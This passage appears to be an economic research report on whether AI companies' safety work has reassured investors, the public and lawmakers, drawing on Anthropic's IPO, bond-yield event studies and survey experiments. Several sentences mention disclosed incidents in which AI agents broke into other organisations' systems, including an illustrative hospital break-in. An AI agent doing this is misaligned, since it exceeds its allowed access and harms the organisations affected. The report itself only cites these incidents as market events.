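Anthropic's growth could explain much of the demand. Its annualized revenue was $81 billion by the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. It had 11,900 customers each paying at least $100,000 a year, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025.

There were also few shares to buy. Financial Express reports orders for six or seven times as many as Anthropic was offering. The company and some existing holders sold 980 million shares, only about 7% of those outstanding, based on the valuation given by The Tech Portal. Most other holders had agreed, with some exceptions, not to sell for up to 180 days. OpenAI was still private, so investors who wanted a company that did little except build frontier AI had hardly any alternative. Sam Altman told Semafor that week that demand for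 AI shares far exceeded supply.

Some of the buyers had reasons to buy beyond Anthropic's merits as an investment. AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and other technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately, and several of them earn money from Anthropic's spending on computing. Bankers also tend to price new shares low enough to rise on the first day, which rewards early investors. SpaceX's shares opened 11% above their offer price in June.

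Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and had committed nearly $900 billion to computing. Jensen Huang had suddenly resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, and the main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day of Anthropic's debut. Demand for the shares was strong despite all this, but people could have wanted them for many reasons unrelated to safety.

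Safety work may still have raised the share price indirectly. Anthropic tries to win business customers by stressing how careful it is. If some of them choose Claude for that reason, safety work increases Anthropic's revenue and makes its shares more valuable, even if no investor thinks AI has become safer. Those customers may have been reassured, but probably more about leaks of private data and wrong answers than about catastrophe.

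### More telling evidence from investors

Financial analysts often publish the reasoning behind their valuations, which readers can't learn from a share price. Suppose an analyst expects Anthropic to earn $8.30 a share every year forever, and thinks investors need a 10% annual return to accept the risk. Dividing $8.30 by 0.10 gives a value of $83. If the analyst then lowers the required return to 9% because the company's safety framework makes a ruinous accident less likely, the value rises to about $92. A note that gave this explanation would be direct evidence that safety work had reassured an investor. Readers could also check whether the reassurance was warranted, for instance by seeing whether the analyst relied on Anthropic's lapsed pledge to pause.

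PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 8.0 for what it called governance optionality, but it was assessing matters such as the founders' control and the status of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A good governance score would therefore not be enough to show reassurance about AI risk. Investors may even count the company's commitment to safety against it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would discount the shares because Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests with the benefit of humanity.

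Another test is an event study of safety incidents, which compares share prices just before and just after each incident. The analyst subtracts the average movement of rivals' shares to remove the effect of industry-wide news. For example, if Anthropic's shares fell 6% after one of its agents broke into a hospital's computers, and its rivals' shares fell 2% on average, the estimated effect of the incident on Anthropic in particular would be a fall of four percentage points.

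The rivals' 2% also matters. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them. The movement of Anthropic's shares after an incident at a rival would therefore show whether investors think its safety work sets it apart. If its shares fell as far as the rival's, investors probably don't think so. If its shares held steady, investors may trust its precautions, or they may expect it to win the rival's customers.

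The break-ins disclosed between July and September came before Anthropic's shares began trading, so they can't be checked against its share price. Comparisons with other companies will also be rough until OpenAI lists, because Google, Meta and SpaceX have large businesses outside AI. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on 30 November, the morning the delay to its next model became news. But the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. Attentive investors also already knew about the delay, if the blogger is right about the October prospectus.

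Reassurance should appear as a weaker reaction to equally serious news, so an analyst would need several incidents to detect it. If Anthropic's shares fell four points more than its rivals' after one break-in and only one point more after a similar break-in a year later, its safety work in between might have reassured investors. They might also have reacted less because they noticed that the first break-in never led to a fine.

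## Bond yields around AI model releases

The chance of extinction cancels out of share prices but still affects how much people save. People who doubt there will be a future have less reason to save, so if many lenders feared a catastrophe, borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), therefore proposed watching long-term interest rates for signs of what investors expect from AI. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later found that these rates tend to fall around AI model releases. Investors may have become less afraid of a catastrophe, but several other changes would also lower rates.

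### From saving to an interest rate

A government borrows by selling bonds, which are promises to make fixed payments on fixed dates. A bond's yield is the yearly return to a buyer who holds it until the last payment. Because the payments are fixed, the yield falls when the price rises. A bond that pays $100 in ten years yields 4.1% a year if it costs $66.91, and 4.0% if it costs $67.56.

The theory concerns the real interest rate, r, which is the rate after inflation. A saver can spend a dollar this year, or lend it and spend the proceeds next year. The rate settles at the level where the saver has no preference between the two. Four things affect that level.

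1. People are impatient. If a pleasure next year counts for d less than the same pleasure now, the saver needs interest of d to wait, so r = d.
2. People who expect to be richer next year will have less need of an extra dollar then. Economists usually assume that when consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by a%, where a is the saver's risk aversion. If consumption grows by g, the saver needs a × g more interest, so r = d + ag.
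3. An uncertain future makes people save as a precaution, because an extra dollar helps more in a bad year than it loses value in a good one. If the variance of growth is s², this lowers the rate by ½a²s².
4. If there is a yearly chance h that everyone dies, the saver may never spend the proceeds, and needs h more interest to make up for that.

Together these give

r = d + ag − ½a²s² + h

The formula also follows from a single condition. Let x be the growth of consumption in logarithms, with a bell-shaped distribution whose average is g and whose variance is s². The saver is indifferent when

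1 = e^(r − d − h) × average of e^(−ax)

The average on the right equals e^(−ag + ½a²s²), and taking logarithms of both sides gives the formula for r.

Chow and colleagues show that the prospect of either growth or extinction raises real interest rates in three broad families of economic models. The uncertainty term is standard in the theory, and Andrews and Farboodi include a version of it.

Some evidence supports the growth term. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, along with forecasts of inflation in 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If it brings new kinds of goods, for example, people may want to save for them, and rates need not rise.

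The extinction term is harder to check, because no bond market has faced a widely expected extinction. Research on mortality and saving supports it only indirectly. People who fear extinction may also keep saving out of habit, or because they plan for the future in which they survive. In that case, yields would respond less to h than the formula implies.

An analyst can learn little about reassurance from the level of interest rates, and more from how rates change when news arrives. In the forum post that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either advanced AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. In either case, investors might never have worried about an AI catastrophe, so low rates don't show that anyone reassured them.

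### The first study, on 15 releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, studied 15 model releases by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They compared the yields of US government bonds (Treasuries) 15 trading days before and after each release, and also five days before and after. The bonds had maturities (the time until the last payment) of one to 30 years.

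Yields on many of the bonds fell by an average of nearly 0.12 percentage points. The steepest part of the fall began about three days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders get early access to new models. Yields stayed lower for at least three weeks. Corporate bonds and inflation-protected Treasuries followed a similar pattern. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* reports that bond prices fell, but lower yields mean that prices rose.

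The usual statistical formulas can mislead with so few releases, so Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates and checked how often chance alone produced a change as large as the real one. This happened about 3% of the time for ten-year Treasuries over the longer window, and about 19% for one-year Treasuries. The changes were unusual because they were so consistently downward, though their size was not unusual if one ignores direction. Andrews told MIT Sloan that he had thought they might find growth expectations rising, and was very surprised to see yields decline.

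By the formula, a lower r could come from lower expected growth (g), a lower yearly chance of an extreme outcome (h) or greater uncertainty about growth (s). Andrews and Farboodi thought uncertainty explained little, because the rates for different future years fell by roughly the same amount. Greater uncertainty about AI's permanent effect on growth would compound over time and lower the rates for distant years most. That left lower expected growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, or both. If the whole fall came from a lower chance of an extreme outcome, the average release lowered that yearly chance by about 0.21 percentage points.

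This is why the first version allowed for something like reassurance. But in the paper's model, an extreme outcome can be "doom", meaning extinction, or "bliss", a world so rich that nobody needs savings. A bond is worthless to its owner in either case, so yields would fall just as much if investors gave up hope of bliss as if they stopped fearing extinction.

### The second study, on 30 releases

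The revised version of July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers twice as many release dates.

| | July 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 15 in 2023 and 2024 | 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 |
| Companies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI |
| Trading days on each side | 5 and 15 | 15 and 30 |
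| Maturities of ordinary Treasuries | 1 to 30 years | 1 to 30 years |
| Average fall in yields | Nearly 0.12 points for many bonds | More than 0.10 points at some maturities |
| Fall in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, if nothing else changed | 0.21 points per release | 0.098 points per release |

The new version also covers inflation-protected Treasuries with maturities of two to 20 years. The falls in yields lasted about six weeks. Companies released models so often in 2025 that many of the windows around releases overlap, so Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to divide each day's change in yields among nearby releases.

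They then sorted the releases using a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will appear. Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast moved closer to the present around the time of 17 releases, which they treat as good news about AI progress, and further away around the time of the other 13.

Two of their tests check whether chance could explain the falls. The first again uses random dates, but keeps the actual number of releases in each year. The second keeps the actual gaps between releases and shifts the bond data backwards and forwards in time, which allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another. This second test needs extra bond data at the end of the period, so it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025. The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the releases had no effect.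 These are corrected for testing many different bonds.

| Releases | Test | 15 days on each side | 30 days on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Shifted data | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Good news about progress | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Good news about progress | Shifted data | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Bad news about progress | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Bad news about progress | Shifted data | 1.000 | 1.000 |

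The evidence that yields fall around releases is fairly strong over 15 days and weak over 30, where more unrelated news can interfere. The falls seem to come mainly from the good-news releases, but a clear result in one group and an unclear one in the other does not prove that the groups differ. A third test addresses the difference directly. Over 15 days, the releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward most tended to have the largest falls in yields, with a rank correlation of about 0.50 for ten-year Treasuries (1 is a perfect match). Over 30 days, the correlation was only 0.15, which could easily be chance.

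### What good news about progress changes

When only the first version existed, a possible simple explanation was that new models had disappointed investors. If AI proved weaker than they had hoped or feared, they would expect less growth, a lower chance of extinction and a lower chance of utopia, all of which would lower yields.

If that story were right, yields would fall most around bad news about progress, but Andrews and Farboodi found the reverse. Anyone who still thinks h fell must explain why investors considered extinction or utopia less likely just as powerful AI seemed to be getting closer. Perhaps they saw a capable model behave well and concluded that such models are controllable. They would then have grown calmer as the technology advanced, which is the kind of reassurance that most needs checking against the evidence. But faster progress could just as easily make people expect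 more growth and more danger, and both would raise yields.

The bad-news releases may also have been good news to investors, only slightly less so than the good-news releases. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the average forecast probability rose by 0.5 percentage points around the bad-news releases and by 1.3 points around the good-news ones.

Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary Treasuries with inflation-protected ones of the same maturity. Neither payment is any use if everyone dies before it arrives, so a change in h alone should move both prices by the same percentage. At longer maturities, ordinary Treasuries gained more, so something other than h must have changed. The obvious candidate is lower expected inflation, though a change in h could still explain part of the fall in yields.

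The size of the total fall also makes it harder to believe that h explains everything. Thirty falls of 0.098 points add up to about 2.9 points. A probability cannot drop below zero, so unless other news kept pushing h back up between releases, investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of extinction or utopia of at least 2.9%, or about 45% over 20 years. Some people in the AI industry hold views like this, but it would be surprising if the bond market as a whole did.

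### Three explanations for a fall of 0.10 points

Suppose that risk aversion is 2 and that, before a release, impatience is 0.5%, expected growth is 1%, the standard deviation of growth (s) is 2% and the yearly chance of extinction is 0.2%. The formula gives

r = 0.5% + 2 × 1% − ½ × 2² × (2%)² + 0.2% = 2.62%

The third term is only 0.08%, because 2% squared is 0.04%. After the release, the real interest rate is 2.52%. Any one of the following changes would account for the difference.

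| What investors changed their minds about | Before | After | Effect on the interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of extinction, h | 0.20% | 0.10% | −0.10 points |
| Expected growth, g | 1.00% | 0.95% | −0.10 points |
| Standard deviation of growth, s | 2% | 3% | −0.10 points |

In the first row, investors believe they are half as likely to die in an AI catastrophe. In the second, they expect to be slightly poorer, and in the third, they are more nervous about the economy. Only the first is reassurance about catastrophe. Several beliefs can also change at once. If investors came to fear extinction more, with h rising from 0.20% to 0.30%, but also cut their growth forecast from 1% to 0.90%, the interest rate would still fall by 0.10 percentage points, and an analyst who read the fall as reassurance would miss that fear of extinction had risen.

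A different value of a changes the second and third rows. With a risk aversion of 5, expected growth would have to fall by only 0.02 points. The first row stays the same, because h enters the formula without a multiplier.

The test that Andrews and Farboodi used to rule out uncertainty does not fully exclude the explanation in the third row. It can detect uncertainty about AI's permanent effect on growth, because that uncertainty compounds over the years. But if investors instead expect larger economic fluctuations, with each year's independent of the last, rates for all future years fall by the same amount, which is the same pattern a lower h or g would produce.

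### Open and closed models

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), a response to the first version of the study, examines whether the pattern holds for a wider set of models. It covers 47 models from late 2022 to 2025, of which 24 were closed and 23 were open. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, while anyone can download the weights of an open model and modify it.

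The typical long-term Treasury yield fell by roughly 0.10 percentage points around closed releases, over a window of 15 trading days on each side. It rose by about the same amount around open releases, and the change for all releases together was close to zero. The contrast is larger in estimates that allow for overlapping windows, with 30-year Treasury yields falling by 0.13 to 0.18 points around closed releases and rising by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The difference between the two groups is clearer than the rise around open releases, which was not distinguishable from the general trend in some of Björkegren's tests.

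Björkegren suggests that yields may respond differently to open and closed releases because open models let many more companies invest in AI, and those companies borrow to do so, which pushes interest rates up. Fear of catastrophe could also explain the difference. Some critics think open models are more dangerous, because users can strip out the safeguards and the developer can't recall the model. If investors agreed, h would rise after an open release and fall after a closed one. But Björkegren's results for inflation-protected bonds are smaller, so part of the difference comes from expected inflation, which has no direct connection with extinction.

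Björkegren did not find that yields moved differently when Metaculus forecasters brought their dates forward. This conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's 2026 result, though he used a different set of releases and his estimates for the combination of licence and forecast are very imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, yields still fell around good news, but the evidence was weaker.

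### Chosen dates and other news

Researchers can disagree about which AI releases count as major because there is no official list. Andrews and Farboodi dated xAI's Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024 in the first version of their paper and to 15 May in the second. They left DeepSeek out of the second version's main sample because its models rarely reached the top of a public ranking. This rule is reasonable, but it removed the only company with open flagship models, and Björkegren's results suggest that such a choice could affect the findings.

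The windows are also wide enough to overlap. Each covers 61 trading days, 30 on either side of the release date, and there were 16 release dates in 2025 alone. An average trading day that year fell inside nearly four windows. The regression can separate the releases only by assuming that yields respond to each in the same way.

Other news could have moved yields at the same time. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank sent investors looking for safety. Andrews and Farboodi checked whether a few such coincidences explained their results. Yields fell by a similar amount around good-news releases when they removed any one date. When they removed two or three, yields still fell, but for some combinations of dates the fall was no longer statistically significant.

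Long-term yields still fell significantly around good-news releases after controlling for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the mood of the news. The result also held when the random dates came only from days with other scheduled events, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions. These checks make coincidence less likely, but they cannot rule out the influence of news that none of the controls captures.

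### Other reasons to buy a safe bond

Even if AI releases caused the falls in yields, investors might have wanted more Treasuries without changing their minds about growth or catastrophe. Economists have offered several explanations of this kind.

One possible explanation for the falls in yields is that AI makes rich people richer, and rich people save a larger share of what they have. Some of the new savings go into safe assets such as Treasuries, which raises their price and lowers their yield. This fits the falls around good news about AI progress, when owners of AI companies would expect to gain most.

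Another possible explanation is that the gains may go to people other than those who set bond prices. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces an abstract by Caleb Maresca describing a model in which growth accelerates from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. Wealth moves towards people who own risky investments. Everyone else may expect to consume less, and would want to save in preparation. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that AI might displace workers, which would have a similar effect, but said the study had no specific evidence for this. Maresca finds only a muted effect on long-term yields, so his model may explain the direction of the falls better than their size.

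Yields may also have fallen because AI might make the US government more likely to repay its debts. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue far more than it raises spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's debt. On this view, lower yields are a sign of optimism about AI. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change around the releases in the price of insurance against a US default, which should have fallen if this explanation were right.

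None of these explanations involves h. An analyst would have to show that they account for only part of a fall in yields before treating the fall as reassurance about catastrophe. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot determine from their data which explanation is right.

### Could a fall in yields show reassurance?

Suppose that yields fall by 0.10 percentage points after a release and that the evidence supports lowering the yearly chance of extinction by 0.02 points. If the whole fall in yields came from a fall in h, then investors' unwarranted reassurance is 0.08 points. If it all came from lower growth expectations or demand for safe assets, there is none. The bond market measures r precisely, but the estimate of unwarranted reassurance depends on how much of the change in r is attributed to h.

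The falls are also poor evidence about company safety work, because the study uses the dates of model releases, from which investors mainly learn what AI can do. Companies often publish a system card on the same day, so the change in yields reflects news about both safety and capability. Neither version of the study includes the dates on which companies published or revised their safety frameworks. An event study of those dates would test the effect of safety work more directly, though a revised framework may attract too little attention to move the market for US government debt.

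The releases end in December 2025, before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Those events gave investors reasons to raise their estimate of h. If yields did not rise around that time, bond investors may have been too calm, or they may not have been thinking about extinction when they priced the bonds.

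## Separating the effect of company safety work from other causes

An analyst who could prove that investors had become less afraid of an AI catastrophe would still have to find out why. Attribution means estimating how much of a change would not have happened without a particular cause. Nobody can observe a world in which the companies published no safety frameworks, so the analyst needs a substitute, such as a group of people who never heard of the frameworks.

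### Seven other reasons for calm

At least seven other causes could make people calmer about AI. Each predicts a pattern that company safety work does not.

| Rival cause | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Publicity with no safety work behind it | An empty announcement calms people as much as a detailed framework |
| Party loyalty | Only supporters of the party in power grow calmer, and the effect reverses when the other party wins |
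| Familiarity with the products | People grow calmer as they use AI more, even if they know nothing about safety policies |
| Financial interest | People grow calmer after they buy AI shares or take a job that depends on AI |
| Competition with China | People drop precautions while still rating the danger as high, especially after news of Chinese progress |
| Government statements | Calm follows officials' speeches, mainly among people who trust those officials |
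| No visible disaster | Calm grows slowly, whatever the companies publish, and disappears after a serious accident |

The effect of publicity is hard to separate from the effect of safety work because a real safety framework also attracts publicity. But the publicity may not calm many people. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about the regulations that AI companies propose. Of those adults, 43.3% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9.1% thought they were mainly to protect the public.

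Party loyalty has limits too. Verasight's June survey (2026) also found that 48% of Republicans supported an AI proposal even with Senator Bernie Sanders's name attached. An analyst could test the effect of party loyalty by showing people the same safety framework praised by either a Republican or a Democrat.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports that people who are more familiar with AI systems tend to trust them more, though this could be because trusting people are more willing to use AI. Comparing countries helps to rule out safety frameworks as the only cause of changes in trust, because a company generally has one framework worldwide. Laughlin found that net trust in ChatGPT rose by 9.9 points in India and fell by 6.5 in Australia in the year to April 2026. Familiarity does not explain all of the changes either. In Japan, trust rose along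 with use, but in the US it began to fall in late 2025 while use kept growing.

Laughlin's figures are also consistent with financial interest increasing people's trust in AI companies. Among Americans earning at least $100,000, trust in these companies to use AI responsibly exceeds distrust by 11 percentage points, while among those earning under $50,000, distrust exceeds trust by 22 points. But high earners differ from low earners in many ways besides owning more shares. Interviewing the same people before and after they invest would be a better test.

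The effect of competition with China is difficult to separate from the effect of party affiliation. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, Fox News (2026) asked whether the US should coordinate AI regulation with other countries. Six in ten Democrats said it should, while six in ten Republicans preferred that it act independently. The question was not about China in particular, but the split suggests that an analyst studying the effect of international rivalry should compare people within the same party. Government statements cause a similar problem. The White House accord combined company promises with the president's approval, so an analyst cannot tell from its date alone which of the two, if either, reassured people.

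The absence of a disaster can reassure experts as well as the public. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. According to the paper, those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because a shuttle with a one-in-20 chance of exploding on each flight would complete nine flights 63% of the time.

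A quiet period can also result from safety work, if safeguards prevented accidents. Some of the calm would then be warranted, even among people who had never heard of the safeguards. Alternatively, the period may only seem quiet because companies did not disclose what went wrong. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report on the behaviour of its Bing chatbot.

### Tracing a clause to its source

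The most direct way to study lawmakers is to find out why a particular precaution disappeared from a bill.

1. Choose the precaution, such as the outside audits that California dropped from SB 53.
2. Collect every dated draft and find the two between which the precaution disappeared.
3. Gather the submissions, hearing transcripts, emails and drafting notes from the preceding weeks.
4. Look for anyone who argued that the precaution was unnecessary because companies already took it, and check whether officials repeated the argument.
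5. Search just as carefully for other reasons, such as cost, trade secrets or competition with China.

The analyst will probably need public-records requests and interviews with legislative staff, since important conversations are often unpublished. Who wrote each submission also matters. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the 17 people who wrote an influential article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose. An analyst should not count the article as a purely academic opinion, though those ties do not make its argument wrong.

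This method fails when officials give a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds. A legislator who fears losing a company's jobs may instead say that the company's safety framework is adequate. Casper and colleagues describe another such reason, that there isn't yet enough evidence to act, which tobacco and fossil fuel companies used for years to delay regulation. Lawmakers who give this reason for not regulating AI may have been influenced by something companies did other than safety work.

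Even when tracing succeeds, it shows that reassurance affected one clause, not how calm lawmakers are in general.

### Safety publications and capability releases

An event study could cover more people. Andrews and Farboodi used one to examine bond yields around the release of new models. An analyst could adapt their method to compare how people's concern changes after companies publish safety frameworks, risk reports and outside test results with how it changes after they release more capable models. Both kinds of event bring a company attention, so if people become equally calm after both, attention is a more likely explanation than safety work.

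The outcome could be the share of people who are worried about catastrophe, measured daily. The analyst would then estimate

change in worry on a given day = Σaⱼ + Σbⱼ + other news

where aⱼ is the effect of a safety publication j days away, bⱼ is the effect of a capability release j days away, and each sum includes only events close enough to matter. A day that falls near both kinds of event gets both terms. Adding up the a's over the whole period around a publication gives its total effect, and adding up the b's does the same for a release.

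Suppose worry falls by 0.8 percentage points around safety publications and by 0.5 around capability releases. If attention had the same effect in both cases, the safety content accounts for the remaining 0.3 points. The analyst should report both changes as well as the difference, because the difference alone can mislead. If capability releases raise worry by 0.5 points and safety publications have no effect, the difference will still look like 0.5 points of reassurance.

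The design needs dates on which only one kind of event happened, and these are scarce because companies often publish safety results with a new model. It must also allow for leaks. Andrews and Farboodi note that METR received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its public release, and outsiders may see safety documents early too.

Another difficulty is that even daily polls reach few people over short periods. Morning Consult interviews people about AI brands every day, but even at its highest rate of 5,000 a month, it reaches only about 1,700 in ten days. Comparing two ten-day periods could easily miss a change of less than three percentage points, and at 700 interviews a month it could miss a change of nine points.

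Companies also choose when to publish. If a company releases a new safety policy after a scandal, worry may already be at its peak and about to fall on its own. The analyst could check this by looking at what happened after similar scandals when the company published nothing.

### Companies that changed their policy

Another approach is to compare a company that changed its safety policy with companies that did not. The analyst measures how risky people think each company's models are before and after the policy change, then subtracts the average shift at the other companies from the shift at the company that changed its policy, as in the test of share prices after safety incidents.

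The estimated effect of a company's safety work depends heavily on which companies it is compared with. Laughlin measured trust in AI brands over the year that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

| Comparison | Change in its net trust | Change in Anthropic's net trust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −2.2 | +1.4 | +3.6 |
| Gemini | +6.0 | +1.4 | −4.6 |
| Average of the nine other brands | −1.7 | +1.4 | +3.1 |

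An analyst would not be justified in claiming that weakening the policy raised trust in Anthropic by 3.6 points, or that it lowered it by 4.6, because the year began ten months before the change and most Americans had no opinion of Anthropic. To avoid picking a convenient rival, the analyst should choose comparison companies beforehand, using those whose figures had moved in parallel with Anthropic's in earlier years.

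There are also very few companies. Anthropic had the second-largest rise, after Gemini, but even the largest would have been weak evidence, because if ten brands were equally likely to move for any reason, each would have a one-in-ten chance of rising the most.

The comparison also assumes that one company's policy does not affect opinions of the others. If Anthropic's retreat made people more nervous about every AI company, subtracting the change in opinion of its rivals would remove part of the effect. This design might work better with insurers than with the public, because insurers have a reason to read the developers' policies. An analyst could ask several insurers to price the same coverage for each developer, before and after one developer changed its framework.

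### What experiments have found

A randomised experiment assigns people to groups by chance, so the groups should differ only by luck in their politics, wealth and experience of AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines.

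The table shows how the headlines about the threat to humanity changed ratings of AI's capability to cause each kind of harm.

| Experiment and scale | Existential harm | Immediate harm |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.18 |
| Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | +0.12, uncertain |
| Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31, uncertain | +0.14, uncertain |

"Uncertain" means the result was not statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is 7% of the distance from the lowest answer to the highest. A few headlines can therefore slightly change what people say about existential risk.

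*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The fourth, meant as a neutral baseline, was a WIRED article about a new way to block malicious uses of AI. That article describes safety work, so it might have reassured the experts who read it. A difference between them and the other groups could mean that the warnings frightened experts, that the article calmed them, or both.

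*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested messages about the risks of using chatbots for health information. One group saw a generic disclaimer. The other four groups saw messages that were either general or specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the risks arise. The researchers predicted that fuller messages would lower trust but make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

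None of these experiments isolates the effect of company safety work on how likely people think a catastrophe is. The closest parallel is from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether voluntary measures by companies made voters, activists and government officials less supportive of strict laws. According to a summary by Malhotra (2019), the researchers first asked people about a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then described a voluntary alternative, which could be demanding (70% recycled plastic) or modest (30%), and which either all companies or only half would adopt. Finally, they asked about the strict rule again.

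Voluntary measures reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, most of all when the whole industry took part. In the researchers' simulated contests over regulation, supporters of strict rules won 68% of the time without voluntary measures, 16% when every company adopted a modest measure, and 4% when every company adopted a demanding one. Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may be effective.

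If people treat AI the same way, a dozen weak safety frameworks could do more to discourage legislation than one strong framework. But the experiment measured support for laws, not fear of harm, so participants may have thought plastic was as harmful as before and decided that the companies' measures would make a ban unnecessary. People may also react differently to a possible catastrophe than to food packaging.

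### A framework with and without its limits

An experiment on AI companies could use four groups, each reading a text of about the same length. The averages below are invented.

| Group | What it reads | Average estimate of the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An article unrelated to AI | 20% |
| 2 | A company's statement that it takes safety seriously, with no details | 18% |
| 3 | An accurate summary of the company's safety framework | 16% |
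| 4 | The same summary, with the framework's limits | 19% |

Afterwards, all participants estimate the percentage chance of a clearly described catastrophe within ten years and say whether they would support a particular precaution, such as compulsory audits. Hoes and Gilardi also gave some participants a petition on responsible AI development to sign, which takes slightly more effort than answering a question.

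In the table, reading about the framework lowers the average estimate by four points. Publicity could account for half of that drop, since the statement without details lowers the estimate by two. Adding the framework's limits raises the estimate by three points, so most of the calming effect depends on leaving them out. These limits might include the company's freedom to rewrite the framework and any exceptions to its promise to delay dangerous models.

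Some evidence suggests that readers would respond to such information. In a survey experiment with 2,112 Swiss voters, *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* found that accusing companies of greenwashing made people think self-regulation was less effective. But candour can also reassure people. In *Safety Nudges*, 13 participants described on-screen warnings about a chatbot as a reminder, a check, a safety net or a source of reassurance. Readers may similarly trust a company more because it admits gaps in its framework.

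The experiment needs a large sample. If people's estimates typically vary by about 25 points (the standard deviation), detecting a two-point difference between two groups with the usual 80% chance of success takes roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 2² = 2,450 people per group

or 9,800 in total, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

Even a successful experiment would show only what happens when people read about a framework. Most people never do, so its nationwide effect could be close to zero. The effect could also fade within days, which a second survey a few weeks later would help detect. Extending the result to lawmakers requires more evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes a similar point about Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which leave open how stories about AI risk affect regulators' attention and institutions' priorities.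 Malhotra and his colleagues recruited government officials for their environmental study, so an experiment on officials' views of AI should be feasible.

### Worry about jobs as a placebo

A placebo outcome is one that the suspected cause should not affect. Safety frameworks deal with dangers such as biological weapons and sabotage, so they should not change how many people worry about losing their jobs to AI. If worry about those dangers and worry about jobs fall together, the likelier cause is something general, such as greater optimism about technology.

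The analyst asks the same people about catastrophe and jobs, repeats both questions later, and subtracts the change in worry about jobs from the change in worry about catastrophe. If the share worried about catastrophe falls by eight percentage points and the share worried about jobs falls by six, only two points can be attributed to safety work or anything else that affects only worry about catastrophe.

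Job worries can also help detect the effect of party loyalty. In early 2026, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). If Republicans later become less worried about both jobs and catastrophe, while Democrats do not, party loyalty is a more plausible explanation than a safety framework.

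Subtracting the change in job worries from the change in worry about catastrophe can mislead when jobs are in the news. If layoffs raise job worries by five points and worry about catastrophe stays the same, the result will look like a five-point drop in worry about catastrophe. Using several placebo outcomes, such as worry about privacy and electricity prices, would make this mistake less likely.

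Information about catastrophe may also affect other worries. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, headlines about the threat to humanity raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18, compared with 0.28 for existential harm. An analyst who used the immediate-harm rating as a placebo outcome would have subtracted almost two-thirds of the real effect. The third experiment found a smaller and less certain effect on immediate-harm ratings, so the size of this problem is unclear.

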